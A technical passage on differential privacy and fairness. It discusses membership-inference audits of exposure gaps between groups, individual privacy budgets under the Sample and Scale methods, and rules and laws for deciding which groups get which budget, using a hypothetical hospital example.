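The most direct way to measure a record's exposure is to train many models with it and many without it, and see how well an attacker can tell the two sets apart. This closely matches the definition of differential privacy, but at 400 models per record, auditing 600 records requires training 240,000 models.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of models to 400 in *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*. In each round, their program flips a coin for every record being audited, then trains one model with the records that came up heads and another with the rest, so each record is in half of the 400 models. The program picks a separate error threshold for each record to distinguish the models trained on it from those that were not.

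On 600 MNIST images, the two approaches often gave noticeably different results for single images, but the average difference stayed below one percentage point, and there was no statistically significant difference between the digits. The audit that needs less compute is therefore more reliable for a group's average than for one person.

Yang and colleagues then measured the gap in risk, which is the attacker's average advantage on the most exposed digit minus the average advantage on the least exposed digit. The table shows this gap in percentage points, as measured by three audits.

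| Audit | Without privacy | DP-SGD, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all images | 2.45 | 2.63 |
| One threshold for each digit | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| One threshold for each image | 4.92 | 3.54 |

Private training appears to widen the gap slightly in the first audit and leaves it practically unchanged in the second. When the audit uses a separate threshold for each image, private training shrinks the gap by more than a quarter. Audits based on average behaviour miss much of the risk because an error that is low for one image may be ordinary for another. A clearly written 1 has a low error whether or not the model trained on it, so a threshold that suits most images is of little use for telling whether that image was in the training data.

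The finer audit has a bias similar to the one Kulynych and colleagues found. Picking the best threshold using 200 models trained with an image and 200 trained without it would give an advantage of about 6 points even if the models had learned nothing about the image. Each image appears in the same number of models, so the bias is much the same for all digits and should largely cancel when one digit's result is subtracted from another's, which makes the gaps between digits more trustworthy than the levels of risk.

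The gaps are modest. A 3.5-point difference in advantage means the attacker guesses correctly less than 2 percentage points more often on the most exposed digit. But MNIST is an easy dataset with thousands of images of each digit, and the gap may be larger for a disease with 100 patients.

To reduce the gap, Yang and colleagues change the clip norms during training. They found that digits with a stronger average pull on the model were more exposed. At each step, their program estimates every group's pull, adds noise to the estimate, and lowers the clip norm of groups with a stronger pull than the batch as a whole. It raises the clip norm of groups with a weaker pull, up to twice the normal value. The table shows the effect with ε = 10 for everyone.

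| Dataset | Gap without privacy | Gap with DP-SGD | Gap with adjusted clip norms | Accuracy, DP-SGD | Accuracy, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 4.92 | 3.54 | 2.92 | 94.5% | 92.6% |
| Income (Adult) | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| Law students (Law) | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 89.7% | 89.6% |
| Faces (UTKFace) | 1.75 | 1.19 | 0.74 | 86.8% | 84.6% |

The gap in exposure between groups narrowed on all four datasets, but accuracy fell by about 2 points on the two image datasets. In over 90% of cases, the less exposed groups did not become more exposed.

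The method sets the noise according to the largest clip norm in use, so the stated guarantee is the same for everybody. At a step where a group's clip norm is half the largest, that group loses only about a quarter as much privacy as a group with the largest norm. In effect, the more exposed groups get a smaller budget than the stated one, but the hospital couldn't state that budget beforehand because the clip norms change from step to step.

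### Whether a smaller budget means less exposure

Few experiments have measured exposure when groups have different stated budgets. Boenisch and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with Sample, a method that samples records with stricter budgets less often. Each model used 25,000 images, half with a budget of 10 and half with a budget of 20.

They used a strong attack called LiRA. The attacker trains many "shadow" models, here 512, on random parts of the data. For each image, the attacker works out how confident the models tend to be when they trained on it and when they did not, then checks which pattern fits the target model better. The usual score for such an attack is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member looks more like a member than a randomly chosen non-member does. Guessing gives 0.5.

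The AUC was 0.537 for the images with ε = 10 and 0.581 for those with ε = 20. The group with the stricter budget was less exposed in all five target models, and the difference was statistically significant in four. Boenisch and colleagues assigned the budgets at random, so the images in the two groups were alike and the difference must come from the budgets.

The images with the stricter budget were safer because they entered fewer batches under the same noise. The ceilings set by ε alone can't explain this result, because at budgets of 10 and 20 they allow an attack that is right almost every time. The real limits implied by the batch and noise settings are far lower.

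The attack could tell the groups apart only on average, because their scores overlapped too much to reliably work out which budget a given image had. This is reassuring for a hospital that wants to keep budgets confidential, although Boenisch and colleagues expect the overlap to shrink if budgets are as far apart as 0.1 and 100.

They did not run this test with budgets of 1, 2 and 3, which they used in most of their accuracy experiments. At those budgets, attacks on all three groups might do so little better than guessing that no realistic test could rank the groups. They also did not test groups whose data differ. A strict group of patients with rare diseases might still be more exposed than a lenient group of patients with broken wrists, because the budget and the data would have opposite effects on exposure.

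The images with ε = 10 were less exposed when the training set also included images with ε = 20 than when every image had ε = 10, even though their guarantee was the same in both cases.

### How other people's budgets change a person's exposure

The explanation is the dependence that Kaiser and colleagues found in Sample. Two mechanisms can have the same δ at one value of ε and different δs at other values. For example, suppose the hospital publishes a single total to which each patient contributes at most 1. It could use every record and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4.22, or include each record with a probability of 10% and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.43.

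| | Every record | One record in ten |
|---|---|---|
| ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 1 |
| ε at δ = 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Largest advantage | 0.094 | 0.027 |

In the second version, the total usually contains nothing about a given patient, but when it does include her, the smaller noise makes very revealing results more likely. The value of ε at a tiny δ depends mostly on those rare results. The attacker's advantage depends on typical results, and it is more than three times as large in the first version, which always contains a little information about her.

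Under Sample, other people's budget choices shift a person between versions like these. In the earlier hospital example, 34% of patients were strict and 23% lenient, the noise multiplier was 1.59, and lenient records had a sampling rate of 1.59%. If 90% of patients were strict and 5% lenient, the same calculation would give a multiplier of 2.61 and a rate of 2.61%. A lenient patient would still have ε = 3 at the chosen δ, but his record would enter the batches more often, under more noise. This moves him towards the first version and raises the attacker's largest advantage.

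For a record with ε = 8, Kaiser and colleagues calculated that an attacker's advantage ranges from 0.15 to 0.4. An attacker who starts out 50% sure could therefore be right up to 57.5% of the time at the low end and up to 70% at the high end. The advantage is lower when the other records have more lenient privacy budgets, which fits what happened to the images with ε = 10.

They then ran LiRA on small models trained with Sample, using ten combinations of datasets and budgets. In each one, they raised the share of records with the smaller budget from 20% to 80%. Exposure rose significantly for both budget groups in nine of the ten combinations. Accuracy also mostly fell, in the worst case from 73.5% to 57.2% on recordings of spoken letters.

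Scale largely avoids the problem because each person's budget fixes the whole curve, not just one point on it. Under Scale, measured exposure still varied a little with other people's budgets, but the effect was about ten times smaller. Kaiser and colleagues think the remaining variation arises because the models learn differently under different clip norms.

Changing how Sample picks its noise would not remove the dependence, because each person's sampling rate has to adjust to any shared noise level derived from everyone's budgets. If the program set the noise from the smallest or largest budget in the data, a single person's choice of budget could change everyone else's exposure.

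This also lets someone deliberately raise another person's exposure. Kaiser and colleagues consider two threat models. In the first, the organisation training the model chooses other people's budgets within the limits they agreed to. In the second, a group of contributors coordinates its choices, such as four of the five hospitals training a model together. In both, the target's stated guarantee still holds, so an auditor who checks only ε and δ would notice nothing. When they simulated the first case on credit card default records, 62% of the targeted records became more exposed and the rest were unaffected. An organisation that did this would usually get a less accurate model, and contributors would have to coordinate in large numbers.

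### How far these results apply

The very small δ in these experiments makes the effect look larger than it would be in most projects. In one comparison by Kaiser and colleagues, the advantage varied by 0.16 at δ = 10⁻¹², and by 0.07 at δ = 10⁻³ with a smaller ε that gave roughly similar protection. At the usual δ of around 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶, the variation is probably somewhere in between. However, Google did use a very small δ, about 10⁻¹⁰, for its language model VaultGemma.

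The datasets and networks were also small, often with 2,000 images per class. On the full MNIST dataset with budgets of 4 and 16, the effect was not statistically significant. It appeared with only four digits, 1,000 images of each, and budgets of 16 and 50. The dependence on other people follows from how Sample works, so it exists at any scale, but nobody has measured how much it matters for a large model with small budgets.

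Kaiser and colleagues propose adding a third number, Δ, to each person's guarantee. The hospital would compare two attack curves for a patient, one for the planned training run and one for an ordinary run in which everybody has that patient's ε and δ. Δ limits how far apart the curves may be. Suppose Δ is 0.05 and, in the ordinary run, an attacker with 6% false positives could flag 12% of patients. In the planned run, an attacker with 1% false positives could then flag at most 17%. Other people's choices can raise the largest advantage by at most twice Δ, or 0.10. If a plan exceeds the limit, the hospital can switch to Scale, or add public records with suitable budgets to bring the noise and sampling rates closer to those of the ordinary run.

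The value of Δ depends on which ordinary run is used for comparison, because two runs of DP-SGD with the same ε and δ but different sampling rates also have different curves, even if everybody has the same budget. A hospital that promised Δ = 0.05 would therefore have to publish the settings of the comparison run for patients to know what the promise meant. It could instead promise the whole curve, but Kaiser and colleagues expect that such a promise would have to be loose to leave room for the training method, and that patients would find it even harder to interpret than ε.

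## Who should get which budget

Sample and Scale can enforce almost any budget vector, but the hospital still has to choose one. The choice is hardest when people in a small group are easier to attack than everyone else and also get worse results.

Suppose 9,000 of the hospital's 10,000 patients belong to an ethnic majority and 1,000 to a minority. The hospital trains its readmission model with a budget of 1 and a clip norm of 1 for everyone. The model predicts correctly for 85% of majority patients and 75% of minority patients. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a patient was in the data guesses correctly 52% of the time for majority patients and 56% for minority patients. These figures are invented, but experiments on real models have found both kinds of gap.

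If the hospital changes the minority's clip norm but keeps the noise and the majority's clip norm fixed, the minority's budget changes roughly in proportion. The last column of the table assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that minority patients' gradients always reach the minority's clip norm.

| Minority's clip norm | Minority's budget | Minority's share of the largest possible pull | Attacker is right about minority patients |
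|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | about 0.33 | 3.6% | 52% |
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | about 2 | 18% | 62% |

A smaller budget would protect the minority better and give it less influence on the model. A larger one would do the reverse.

### One budget for everyone

In *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, Abowd and Schmutte (2018) defend a single budget for official statistics. They treat privacy protection as a public good, with one ε that gives everyone in the data the same guarantee. They interpret the "equal protection under the law" that binds most national statistical agencies as requiring an agency to set ε without regard to the characteristics of the people it counts. A single budget also reveals nothing about anyone's group, and no official has to rank groups by how much privacy they deserve.

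At the hospital, though, the equal guarantee leaves minority patients easier to attack. Abowd and Schmutte discuss a related objection from a Census Bureau reviewer, who suggested that privacy loss may depend mostly on a small number of people with unique records. They reply that every record is unique in every statistical database they know of. A household's address, for example, fixes its exact location. This is a good reason to think that ordinary people are at risk too, but it does not show that everybody is equally easy to attack, and the measurements on trained models suggest that some people are easier to attack than others.

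Equal budgets also give unequal accuracy. *Fair Decision Making using Privacy-Protected Data* (2019) found that when officials use private statistics to allocate resources, the noise can lead to unequal treatment of groups, particularly when budgets are small. The budget for any one decision may well be small, because the total has to cover everything an agency publishes. If the hospital spreads a total budget of 1 evenly over 20 statistics, each gets 0.05. If one of those statistics is the readmission rate in each group, and the hospital uses Laplace noise, the standard deviation of the error is 0.3 percentage points for the majority and 2.8 for the minority.

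Decisions with a threshold can make this worse. If a grant for interpreters goes to hospitals with at least 1,000 minority patients, the noise determines whether this hospital gets it.

The hospital could raise the budget for everybody, but then majority patients would give up privacy for accuracy that their own figures don't need. *Fair Decision Making using Privacy-Protected Data* also considers designing a mechanism for each decision. This could work for a few important decisions, but the Census Bureau's data inform thousands.

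### Letting people choose

Boenisch and colleagues think that people's own attitudes to privacy should determine their budgets. A patient who hardly cares about it could choose a budget of 2, and one who has kept a diagnosis secret could choose 0.33. The hospital would not have to sort patients by ethnicity.

The choices may still differ between groups. In *Do Different Groups Have Comparable Privacy Tradeoffs?*, Joshghani, Knijnenburg and colleagues compared answers to two Pew Research Center surveys. In the 2015 survey, non-white respondents attached more importance than white respondents to controlling what information others collect about them and to going out in public without always being identifiable. Women attached more importance than men to both, and to controlling who can get information about them. In the 2017 survey, non-white respondents were more likely to say that someone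 had posted untrue information about them online, and more likely to have had trouble finding a job as a result.

These surveys asked about general attitudes, and nobody in them chose a budget. Joshghani and colleagues report which differences were statistically significant but not how large they were. It is still plausible that minority patients would choose small budgets more often, and this would matter for the hospital. If half of the minority and a fifth of the majority choose the smallest budget in the table, the minority's share of the largest possible pull falls from 10% to 7.9%. Each patient gets the privacy she asked for, but minority patients who kept a budget of 1 may get a worse model because others in their group chose a smaller one.

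People may also choose badly. Boenisch and colleagues warn that an organisation could nudge them into inadequate protection, and that some will misjudge their own risk. They suggest explaining the risk in percentages or frequencies, as doctors do. Like Jorgensen and colleagues, they would let people pick a label instead of a number. A regulator or an ethics committee would set the numbers and make sure that even the least concerned people had enough protection, which in effect puts a cap on the budget. If the cap were 1, no minority patient could choose the budget in the last row of the table. The cap would not improve the minority's accuracy, since it does not affect people who choose very small budgets.

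The privacy level a person chooses can itself be sensitive. Boenisch and colleagues describe a remedy from Alaggan and colleagues, in which a program draws each person's weight at random from a set that depends on their chosen level. People who want the strongest protection get 0, 0.5 or 1, and unconcerned people always get 1. A weight of 1 therefore doesn't reveal what somebody chose, but a third of the people who want the strongest protection get the weakest.

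### Paying for data

Some economists would use a market to set the budgets. Ghosh and Roth cite an essay by Laudon, who proposed a national market where people sell or lease their information for a share of the revenue.

In Ghosh and Roth's model, a standard auction does well when the analyst has a fixed accuracy target. Each patient states the price at which she would accept a given budget. The analyst buys from the lowest bidders and pays them all the same amount, the lowest losing bid. A patient gains nothing by exaggerating, because her bid never sets her payment. *A Theory of Pricing Private Data* (2012) extends the idea from a single survey to a market in which analysts buy noisy answers to their queries.

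The people who care least about privacy are the first to sell their data. If minority patients ask for more money, as the Pew answers suggest they might, the analyst could reach the required number of sellers without buying data from any minority patients. Ghosh and Roth point out that studies that offer everyone the same small reward have this bias too, although nobody sees the price each person would accept.

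Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy: An Economic Method for Choosing Epsilon*, base the payment on expected harm instead of bids. Suppose that a person who stays out of a study expects to lose an amount E from events such as a rise in insurance premiums. Taking part multiplies that expected loss by at most e^ε, so a fair payment is at most

(e^ε − 1) · E.

If E is €100 for a majority patient and €300 for a minority patient, the payments are up to €172 and €515 at ε = 1, and about €11 and €32 at ε = 0.1. The higher payments compensate minority patients for their greater risk, but they make minority data three times as expensive, and an analyst with limited money will be tempted to buy less of it. Hsu and colleagues found that a private study can cost less than one without privacy protection because, although it needs more participants, each faces less risk and can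 accept a smaller payment.

A patient's price also depends on how badly she needs the money. If two patients fear exposure equally and one of them cannot pay her rent, she will probably sell for less, and her privacy will be valued less in the auction. If poverty is more common in the minority, its members could end up with larger budgets because they are poor. The size of this effect would have to be measured, and Abowd and Schmutte note that economists know little about the prices people put on privacy. A legal limit on the budget anyone may sell would reduce the harm, but it would also take income from people who need it, and a limit low enough to protect them might leave them little to sell.

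Markets have a further problem when the statistics are public. Anyone can use a published readmission rate without paying for it, so the buyer's payment reflects only part of the rate's value. *Suboptimal Provision of Privacy and Statistical Accuracy When They are Public Goods* (2019) is about this problem.

### Stronger protection for the most exposed

If the goal is equal risk, the people who are easiest to attack should have the smallest budgets. *Risk-Equalized Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Asiaee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to synthetic data, which are artificial records made to resemble real ones.

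The method uses a tenth of the budget to estimate how rare each record's values are. It then learns the patterns in the data, giving the rarest tenth of records less weight the rarer they are. The limit on a record's privacy loss in this second step is proportional to its weight. With a total budget of 4, each record's privacy loss is at most 0.4 in the first step. In the second step, it is at most 3.6 for a common record and 1.2 for a rare record with a weight of one third, so the rare record's total is at most 1.6. The amount of noise stays the same because it depends on the largest weight, which the common records still have.

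The gains in practice were small. Asiaee and colleagues tested the method on 6,000 simulated records, including 120 planted outliers. At ε = 4, the attacker's advantage against the most unusual tenth of records fell only from 0.760 to 0.728, so those records were still very exposed. On real breast cancer data, the method helped a little at larger budgets. On income and credit data, it gave no consistent improvement. One likely reason is that the scores are based on each value separately, whereas an attacker can exploit unusual combinations of common values.

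The method identifies unusual records without using demographic groups, so a minority patient with a common illness may keep her full weight. To equalise exposure between the groups, the hospital would have to cut the minority's clip norm to 0.33. Attackers would then be right 52% of the time about both groups, but the minority's share of the largest possible pull would fall to 3.6%, and the model's 75% accuracy on the minority would probably fall too. The adjusted clip norms of Yang and colleagues also reduce accuracy somewhat.

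Asiaee and colleagues acknowledge that the synthetic data may represent minorities less well. They recommend treating the strength of the weighting as a policy decision and reporting accuracy for each subgroup. Many patients may consider a leaked diagnosis worse than a missed readmission, which would be a reason to favour equal risk, but the hospital would have to ask them to find out.

### Larger budgets for small groups

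The opposite rule gives small groups larger budgets so that their results are more accurate. In *Privacy Budget Tailoring in Private Data Analysis*, Alabi and Wiggins (2023) developed private regression methods that set each group's budget according to a private estimate of how uncertain its results are. They report large reductions in prediction error for the smallest groups. The rule makes most sense when inaccurate results are a greater danger than weaker privacy, for example when a hospital might choose the wrong treatment for patients with a rare disease.

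Small groups need much larger budgets to reach the same accuracy. To get an error of 0.3 percentage points for both readmission rates, the hospital would have to give the minority nine times the majority's budget. The total budgets over all 20 statistics would then be 9 for the minority and 1 for the majority. A budget of 9 would allow an attacker to go from 50% sure to 99.99% sure. Fitzsimons's lower bound shows that some version of this trade-off is unavoidable when small groups must have the same relative accuracy as large ones.

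Alabi and Wiggins say the minority in their experiments still had enough privacy to withstand re-identification attacks. This is useful evidence about those attacks, but a larger ε also weakens the guarantee against attacks they did not try.

Some of the gain in accuracy may also come from lowering accuracy for the majority. *Individualized PATE* (2022) tested larger budgets for the less common class in an income dataset, with a budget of about 0.7 for the rest of the data. As more records of the less common class got a larger budget, accuracy on that class rose and accuracy on the common class fell. The model also predicted the less common class more often, which would explain part of both changes.

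The main objection is that the minority gains accuracy by losing privacy. At the hospital, doubling the minority's clip norm would raise the attacker's success from 56% to 62%, and minority patients were already the more exposed group. The hospital could first try to improve accuracy without raising the minority's budget. Rosenblatt, Allen and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Spending Privacy Budget Wisely and Fairly*, keep one budget for everybody but divide it unevenly among the features of the data. Features that matter for predicting outcomes in a small group can get a larger share without raising anyone's total.

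### Compensating the exposed group

Naidu (2026), in *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, suggests a different remedy. If a group involuntarily bears more privacy risk than others, the system owes it proportionally more benefit. Naidu measures this with the Privacy-Cost Equity Ratio:

PCER = positive rate / max(overfitting gap, 0.001).

The positive rate is the share of a group that receives a positive prediction, such as a loan approval. The overfitting gap is the model's accuracy on the group's training records minus its accuracy on new records from the same group, or zero if the difference is negative. The floor of 0.001 avoids division by zero. A system is fair in this sense if the ratio is the same for every group.

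Suppose the hospital's model selects 20% of each group for free home visits. Its overfitting gap is 0.5 percentage points for the majority and 1 point for the minority. The model is fair by the usual measure, demographic parity, which compares positive rates. But the ratio of selection rate to overfitting gap is 40 for the majority and 20 for the minority, so the minority gets half as much benefit for its exposure. The hospital could equalise the ratios by offering visits to 40% of minority patients.

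The compensation would go to the wrong people, though. The patients whose records trained the model bear the risk, while the visits go to new patients who may never have been in the data. The two sets of patients share only their ethnicity, so the rule makes sense only if the hospital owes something to the group as a whole.

#### What the experiments found

Naidu tested the ratio on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 US defendants. A positive prediction means the model expects the defendant to reoffend. For ε between 0.5 and 10, the ratio was 155 to 182 higher for African-American defendants than for other defendants. Naidu interprets this to mean that African-American defendants have both greater exposure and worse predictions.

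The figures support only the claim about predictions. At ε = 5, the average overfitting gap was 0.0065 for both groups. At ε = 0.5 and ε = 10, it was slightly smaller for African-American defendants. The difference in the ratio comes from the predictions, because the model's predicted reoffending rate was about 23 percentage points higher for African-American defendants, which the ordinary parity measure already shows.

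The size of the difference also depends on the floor. Under Naidu's own test, a result is an artefact if it grows in proportion as the floor shrinks. At ε = 5, the difference between the groups' ratios was 2.3 with a floor of 0.1, 20 with 0.01, 169 with 0.001 and 1,562 with 0.0001. This growth is almost proportional, so the result fails the test. Naidu still counts it as robust because its sign does not change, but comparing only the predictions would give the same sign.

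The second main result is for Adult Income, a dataset of 46,033 people in which a positive prediction means a high income. The difference in positive rates between white and non-white people was smallest at ε = 5 and ε = 10. The difference in the ratio was smallest without privacy protection, at 30, and ranged from 56 to 84 with private training. An auditor who relied on the ratio would therefore choose to train without privacy protection.

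At ε = 5, private training had reduced the overfitting gap by about 49% for white people and 42% for non-white people, so the reported figures don't show what Naidu suggests, that the gap shrank proportionally more for non-white people. Both groups had become less exposed, and dividing by smaller numbers made the difference between the ratios larger. With a floor of 0.01, the difference was 11.0 without privacy and about 9.5 for budgets of 0.5 and above, so the ranking of the two options reversed.

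The ratio is more informative when the overfitting gaps are well above the floor. In one example, a model without privacy protection classified people in a dataset of online biographies as professors or nurses. It predicted "professor" for 86% of the men and 33% of the women, and its overfitting gap was 2.9 points for men and 4.5 for women. Women were more exposed and got the higher-status label less often. Their ratio was 7.5, compared with 29.3 for men.

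#### Problems with the proxy and the benefit

The overfitting gap limits the success of only one simple attack, which compares a record's error with a fixed threshold. Kulynych and colleagues showed that a stronger attack can succeed even when the gap is zero. Naidu ran a version of the simple attack on every model, and its score was on average only 0.0013 above the 0.5 that guessing would give. The scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the overfitting gaps, so the gap does track this weak attack, but a group with a small gap could still be vulnerable to stronger ones.

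Counting positive predictions as a benefit causes a worse problem when those predictions do harm. Suppose a model flags 40% of each of two groups as likely to reoffend, and the overfitting gap is 0.5 points for the first group and 1 point for the second. The ratios of positive predictions to overfitting gap are 80 and 40. To make them equal, a court would have to flag the second group twice as often. Naidu notes that the ratio measures harm in such cases and needs a different interpretation, but the second group then appears to suffer less harm because it is more exposed. If the formula counted correct or favourable decisions instead, a higher ratio would at least be better for the group.

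Naidu prefers compensation to equal exposure because ordinary DP-SGD has no control over how much the model memorises from each group. Both Scale and the method of Yang and colleagues provide some control by changing clip norms, so equal exposure is easier to achieve than Naidu assumes. Naidu presents the ratio as a diagnostic based on one ethical position among several, and says affected communities should help define benefit and fair compensation.

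### Budgets as a social choice

Each of these rules trades one person's privacy against another's accuracy, and how much each is worth cannot be settled mathematically. Abowd and Schmutte treat the decision like any other choice about public spending. In their framework, an agency should increase ε until the harm from a little more privacy loss equals the benefit from a little more accuracy, counting everyone affected, including people who cannot opt out.

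Their example is a US programme that funds school districts according to their number of disadvantaged children. With 13,000 districts and Laplace noise, the total squared error in the counts is 26,000/ε², so the benefit of slightly increasing ε is proportional to 52,000/ε³. They set the cost of privacy loss at about $1,400 for each of 46 million children, which is the average loss to a victim of identity theft. If privacy and accuracy have equal weight, the best ε is about 2.5, and a district's funding is typically off by about $2,500, or 70 cents per pupil. At ε = 0.1, the error would be about $63,000, or $18 per pupil.

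With "equal weight", the model compares a loss in dollars with an error in squared dollars, so the best ε depends on the currency unit. If Abowd and Schmutte had done the same calculation in cents, the best ε would have been about 11.7. They call the example illustrative and say there is almost no evidence on the social value of public statistics.

The same reasoning extends to separate budgets, although Abowd and Schmutte do not apply it to them. Suppose the hospital publishes one count for each group and cares equally about the errors in both. If every patient loses the same amount from each unit of ε, the minority's best budget is about twice the majority's (the cube root of 9), because only a ninth as many people bear the loss. The minority should get the smaller budget only if each of its members loses more than nine times as much per unit as each majority patient. Weighing privacy loss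 against accuracy therefore tends to favour larger budgets for small groups. Abowd and Schmutte take the requirement of a single budget from the law, not from their calculation. They also mention that people may value equal treatment for its own sake, which would be a reason to keep a single budget.

According to *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting* (2026), the Census Bureau considers several ways of dividing its privacy budget and tests how well each one works for the ways people use the data. A government can also help small groups without changing anyone's privacy. *Optimal Allocation of Privacy Budget on Hierarchical Data Release* (2025) notes that funding formulas can give minorities extra weight. If a health authority divided its money by the square root of each group's share of the population, the hospital's minority would get 25% of the money instead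 of 10%.

### What the law says

Section 9 of the US Census Act forbids any publication that would allow someone to identify the data of a particular person or business. It protects everybody in the same terms, but it does not mention ε. A law like this sets a minimum level of protection, and unequal budgets could satisfy it if all of them were small enough.

Anti-discrimination law raises a more direct difficulty. Title VI of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which include most US hospitals. Giving the minority a larger budget would weaken its privacy because of its ethnicity, and the hospital would have to argue that better care makes up for this. Giving the minority a smaller budget could lead majority patients to complain about weaker privacy and minority patients about a less accurate model.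 When a public body classifies people by race, US courts require a compelling reason and a measure narrowly tailored to it.

The hospital could base budgets on group size or measured exposure instead of ethnicity. Under the EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule can still be indirect discrimination if it puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification.

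The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) supports stronger protection for people who are more exposed, since Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk. But Article 9 prohibits processing data about ethnic origin or health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the provision of medical care. An exception that covers treating a patient may not cover using her diagnosis to set her privacy budget. If budgets depended on diagnosis, the list of budgets would itself be health data, and a hospital would need a legal basis for keeping it.

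None of these laws mentions differential privacy, so applying them to budgets requires interpretation. Naidu notes that neither NIST's guidelines nor the bias-monitoring rules in Article 10 of the EU's AI Act explicitly address how privacy costs differ between groups. Hsu and colleagues suggest that legislators could define which harmful events a private study is liable for, which would give a hospital a firmer basis for estimating what each group could lose.
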